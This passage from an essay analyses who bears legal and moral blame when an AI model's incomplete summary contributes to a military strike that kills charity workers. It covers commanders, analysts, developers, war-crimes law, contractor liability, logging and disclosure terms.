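Simpson then argues that approved software can relieve even an unhurried commander of blame. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts, and AlphaGo calculated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Commentators later suggested that the move had won the game. Simpson expects military software to recommend plans that are just as strange and sometimes just as good. A commander can't judge such a plan on its merits,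 because it looks bad by ordinary military standards. He can only consider how reliable the software is in general, which is mainly the responsibility of the institutions that tested and approved it. If he uses it as instructed and the plan fails, those institutions should answer for the failure. Simpson adds that someone is always responsible for any resulting deaths, but that perhaps nobody deserves blame if the expected benefits justified the risk.

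This argument works much better for plans than for facts. Nobody could be sure AlphaGo's move was good without playing on, but the commander could have found out who was in the warehouse by asking someone to look. Simpson's argument also assumes the institutions did their job. Nobody had tested the complete system in the warehouse case, so the officials who approved it deserve much of the blame, though the commander still deserves some.

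### Why a careless strike often isn't a war crime

The legal duty to verify a target stays with the people who plan or decide on the attack. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, apply this to a hypothetical case from a British defence toolkit. In the case, a commander follows an AI system's advice based on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike kills too many civilians.

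The commander didn't have to test the software himself, because he could rely on experts who had. If he had good reason to trust it, considered the other information available and did everything feasible to verify the target, he broke no law, even though civilians died. If he had no such reason, relying on it was "no better than flipping a coin". Sari and Evans conclude that, on those facts, what the toolkit calls a "tragic outcome" was a violation of the law.

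The warehouse commander probably broke the law too, since he had time to check a building that couldn't move. But a violation of the law of war isn't always a crime. Just Security explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. The relevant offence is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and the commander intended to destroy a rocket store. A sincere mistake about what a building is, however careless, generally doesn't meet that requirement, just as someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant isn't a thief if he thought it was his own.

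The standard is high for good reasons, since a war crime can carry a life sentence and honest mistakes are common in war. But it also gives an officer who fears prosecution a reason to prefer short summaries. If the analyst had passed on the aid agency's warning, the commander would have known about the charity, and bombing it could have been a crime, so the model's omission protects him. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute in Hawaii, raises a similar concern that leaders will treat machine output as "moral insulation".

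The protection for sincere mistakes doesn't cover a commander who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, though prosecutors may struggle to prove what he suspected. Sari and Evans add that some indiscriminate attacks can support an inference that civilians were the real target.

Command responsibility makes a commander answer for his subordinates' crimes if he failed to prevent or punish them. According to *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, it is often proposed as a solution to the responsibility gap. It helps little here because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and the analyst was only careless. Just Security writes that the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. The statute also holds military commanders responsible if they "should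 have known" of their subordinates' crimes. This rule punishes carelessness about those crimes, but it doesn't make a commander's own careless strikes war crimes.

Dereliction of duty is a more promising charge for American military prosecutors. Just Security points out that they needn't prove intent to hit civilians. They must show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even through negligence. The charge would fit an analyst who had been ordered to read the source documents. It would be much harder to prove if her unit's procedure allowed her to rely on the summary, and it doesn't apply to civilian engineers. It could also put the most junior person on trial for a shortage of reviewers that her superiors created.

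Just Security wrote in March that a war-crimes prosecution over Minab was unlikely to succeed on the known facts, but that a specific warning to commanders could matter. CNN has since reported that commanders approved strikes despite warnings about outdated records. But commanders could know that some records were old without knowing that a particular building was a school.

### Can the victims' families sue?

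A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier committed a crime. According to Sari and Evans, a company's conduct also counts as the state's when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But the charity workers' families would usually need their own government to bring a claim against the responsible state. In American courts, the US government keeps its immunity from claims that arise from wartime combat.

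Its suppliers have less protection, as the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) shows. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him badly. The court ruled that federal law didn't block an injured soldier's negligence claims, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged conduct.

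The court also restated an older test for defective equipment. A supplier is not liable under state law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. This generally doesn't protect suppliers of stock products. A commercial language model looks much like a stock product, so its developer might face an ordinary product-liability claim, with families arguing that the model was defective or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. The test also gives suppliers of custom-built systems a reason to disclose faults, because they lose the protection if they don't.

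The families would still find it hard to win. They would have to show that the omission caused the deaths, even though an analyst and a commander both later approved the file. The developer could reply that the lawsuit was challenging the military's decision to strike, and the court left room for protecting contractors in such cases. Hencely was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law, but a foreign family would first have to persuade a court that some American state's law applied. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, people who sue contractors can now make progress by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted. The families would need the contract to show this, and it may be secret.

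Suing an American supplier for complicity has become harder. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the claimants said Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let China identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* explains that the court refused to create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that human-rights lawyers had used against companies. The court also ruled that a separate torture statute doesn't cover aiding and abetting. Its order agreeing to hear the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), excluded the question of whether a supplier must intend the abuse or only know about it.

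The Geneva Conventions don't bind companies directly, but Sari and Evans note that a 1957 British statute makes it an offence for anyone to aid or abet a grave breach of them, and this could include a supplier's staff. However, a person can normally be convicted of aiding a crime only if someone committed it. If the commander's careless belief means that he committed no war crime, the supplier's staff are probably not guilty of aiding one.

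### Does responsibility stay wholly with the commander?

DKI APCSS wants leaders to reassert the "inalienable responsibilities of human command". Holding commanders responsible for a strike also gives them a reason to ask who is in the building. Armed forces already do this with artillery. As Sparrow notes, the officer who orders the fire is responsible even if a shell lands off target.

Sari and Evans write that an AI system's poor design doesn't diminish a commander's obligations, but other people can have obligations too and share responsibility for a wrongful strike. If two lifeguards are chatting while a child drowns, both are to blame, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

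How much blame the commander deserves also depends on the facts. If the army had tested the system well, he had studied recent drone footage, and the developer had concealed the fault, he would deserve little or no blame, though he would still have to explain the strike and report it honestly. If the army punished only him, the developer would have no reason to fix the model. Blaming him alone would also let a government that had cut his reviewers and doubled his targets escape blame.

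### Does a developer who knows of a fault share the blame?

Sparrow argues that manufacturers who make it clear that a weapon may attack the wrong target are no longer responsible if it does, because the people who use it anyway have accepted the risk. This is fair if the warning is useful. An analyst can't act on "AI can make mistakes". But if she knows that the model leaves out relevant passages from 6 per cent of long files, she can expect omissions in two or three of her forty, and the army can split the files or assign another reader.

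In the warehouse case, the developer gave the figure to the integrator but not to the army, and could reasonably expect the integrator to pass it on. If the developer did nothing after learning that no analyst had ever seen the figure, it would share the blame for the deaths. It would deserve far more blame if it had hidden the figure to win the contract.

Even a clear warning doesn't always end the developer's responsibility, because an army can't accept a risk on behalf of the charity's staff. A developer that knows the army is ignoring the warning but keeps supplying the model for the same task is helping the army to do wrong. This is so even if the army would otherwise buy a rival's model, just as a dealer who sells a car to a drunk driver isn't excused because another dealer would have sold him one.

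Still, a developer shouldn't share the blame for a wrongful strike just because it knew the model had faults. Every model has faults, and by that standard anyone who sold software or lorries to an army would share the blame for every accident. The developer's share should depend on how serious the fault is for the uses the developer knows about, and on what it did to prevent harm. Ignorance can be a real excuse, since Microsoft couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers, but it is a poor one for a company that signs a targeting contract and never asks how the output is used.

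Similarly, a contractual disclaimer can settle whether the integrator or the government pays for a failure, but not what either owes to people who never signed the contract.

### Records and contract terms

Parties would find it harder to shift the blame if investigators could see who received which warning, and when. As at Minab, investigators would need the requests sent to the model, its answers and its version. They would also need to know which documents appeared on the analyst's screen, which she opened, and how many files she was assigned that day. If the log shows only that she clicked "accept", they will probably blame her and overlook the superior who set her workload.

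The logs would be easy to store. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, logs of 50 megabytes per target would total 17 gigabytes a day, or about 6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an enemy who stole the logs would learn how the army chooses targets. The army could keep them on a classified network and send a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command, so that the people under investigation couldn't alter it.

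Good logs would also make it riskier for a commander to ignore a warning, since he couldn't deny knowing about a document he had opened. Some officers might respond by opening fewer documents. The army could prevent this by ordering them to read certain sources before approving a strike, because ignoring the order could be dereliction of duty.

Contracts could require the developer to disclose known faults and any error rates it has for the army's own tasks, and require the integrator to show users the relevant ones. A named official would sign to accept the remaining risk for each task. If responsibility moves from commanders to the institutions that approve software, as Simpson expects, investigators will need to know who approved what. The army would have to report errors to the developer, which would have to keep old versions of the model for investigators.

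Armies and suppliers may resist such terms. Discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Küsters and Conradie argue that accountability is now treated as an operational liability. The families would still depend on the state to open the logs. A law could give an independent investigator access to them whenever a strike appears to have killed civilians, and set a deadline for publishing the findings. The deadline should run from the date of the strike, not from the end of the military's own inquiry.
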